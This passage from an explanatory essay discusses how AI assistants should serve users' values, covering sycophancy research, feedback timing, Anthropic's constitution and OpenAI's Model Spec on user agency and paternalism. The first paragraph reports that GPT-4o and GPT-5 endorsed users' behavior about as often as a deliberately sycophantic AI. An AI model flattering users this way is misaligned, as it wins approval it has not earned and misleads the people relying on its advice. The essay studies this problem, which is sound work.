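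Flattery is another way for an AI to win approval it has not earned. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people found an assistant more competent, trustworthy and satisfying when it shared their opinions. Systems that weren't built to flatter can also pose this risk. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from one of their experiments, both models endorsed users' behavior about as often as the deliberately sycophantic AI had. After a year with such an assistant, someone may sincerely endorse its influence, but for bad reasons.

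Asking users at better times would help with some of this. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking them for a judgment when they receive an answer and again once they have seen its consequences. This would reveal advice that sounded wise but turned out badly. It would be less useful for detecting gradual changes in what people want, since users sometimes reconstruct their preferences along the way. Researchers would need a comparison group without the AI to detect those changes. They could also show people how they have changed and ask whether they approve of how it happened. The man might be content with his evenings and still dislike learning that an app had trained him out of reading.

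### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The companies' own documents set a much more modest target than idealized values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. Its lead authors include Carlsmith, whose essay doubts the authority of idealized selves. Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind a request, and the unstated standards that the answer should meet. It should weigh the user's long-term well-being along with her immediate interests.

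Along with this concern, the constitution asks Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life, and it warns against paternalism. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it her way. When users rely on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A programmer who is happy never to learn a particular language can hand over the work, but a student who wants to learn it may be better off if Claude leaves some of the work to her.

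OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models increasingly need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version is organized around five values: care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and staying faithful to what people intend. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Models should also use context such as earlier conversations to work out what a user intends and prefers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, so the reorganization may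 matter less than it appears to.

Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who asks for box A when his diamond is in box B, shows how far these aims are from full idealization. An AI that served Fred's extrapolated volition would have reason to give him box B. An assistant that followed Anthropic's constitution would tell him where the diamond is and let him decide. Both approaches aim to serve the desire behind Fred's request, but only the second gives him a chance to correct the AI if it is wrong about the diamond. Most people took the second approach with strangers in the experiment with gambles.

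The modest aim still requires judgments about what is good for people. An assistant has to decide when to mention a user's long-term interests, because doing so at every request would soon annoy people. Training could also give it a biased idea of flourishing, as the trustee experiment suggests, though a user can argue with a biased remark more easily than with a decision already made.

Respect for individual decisions also works best when a decision mainly affects one person. Elena and Walter live under the same immigration law, and neither should decide it alone. Even if a government's AI adviser helped each of them choose well, it would still need a rule for weighing their views against each other.
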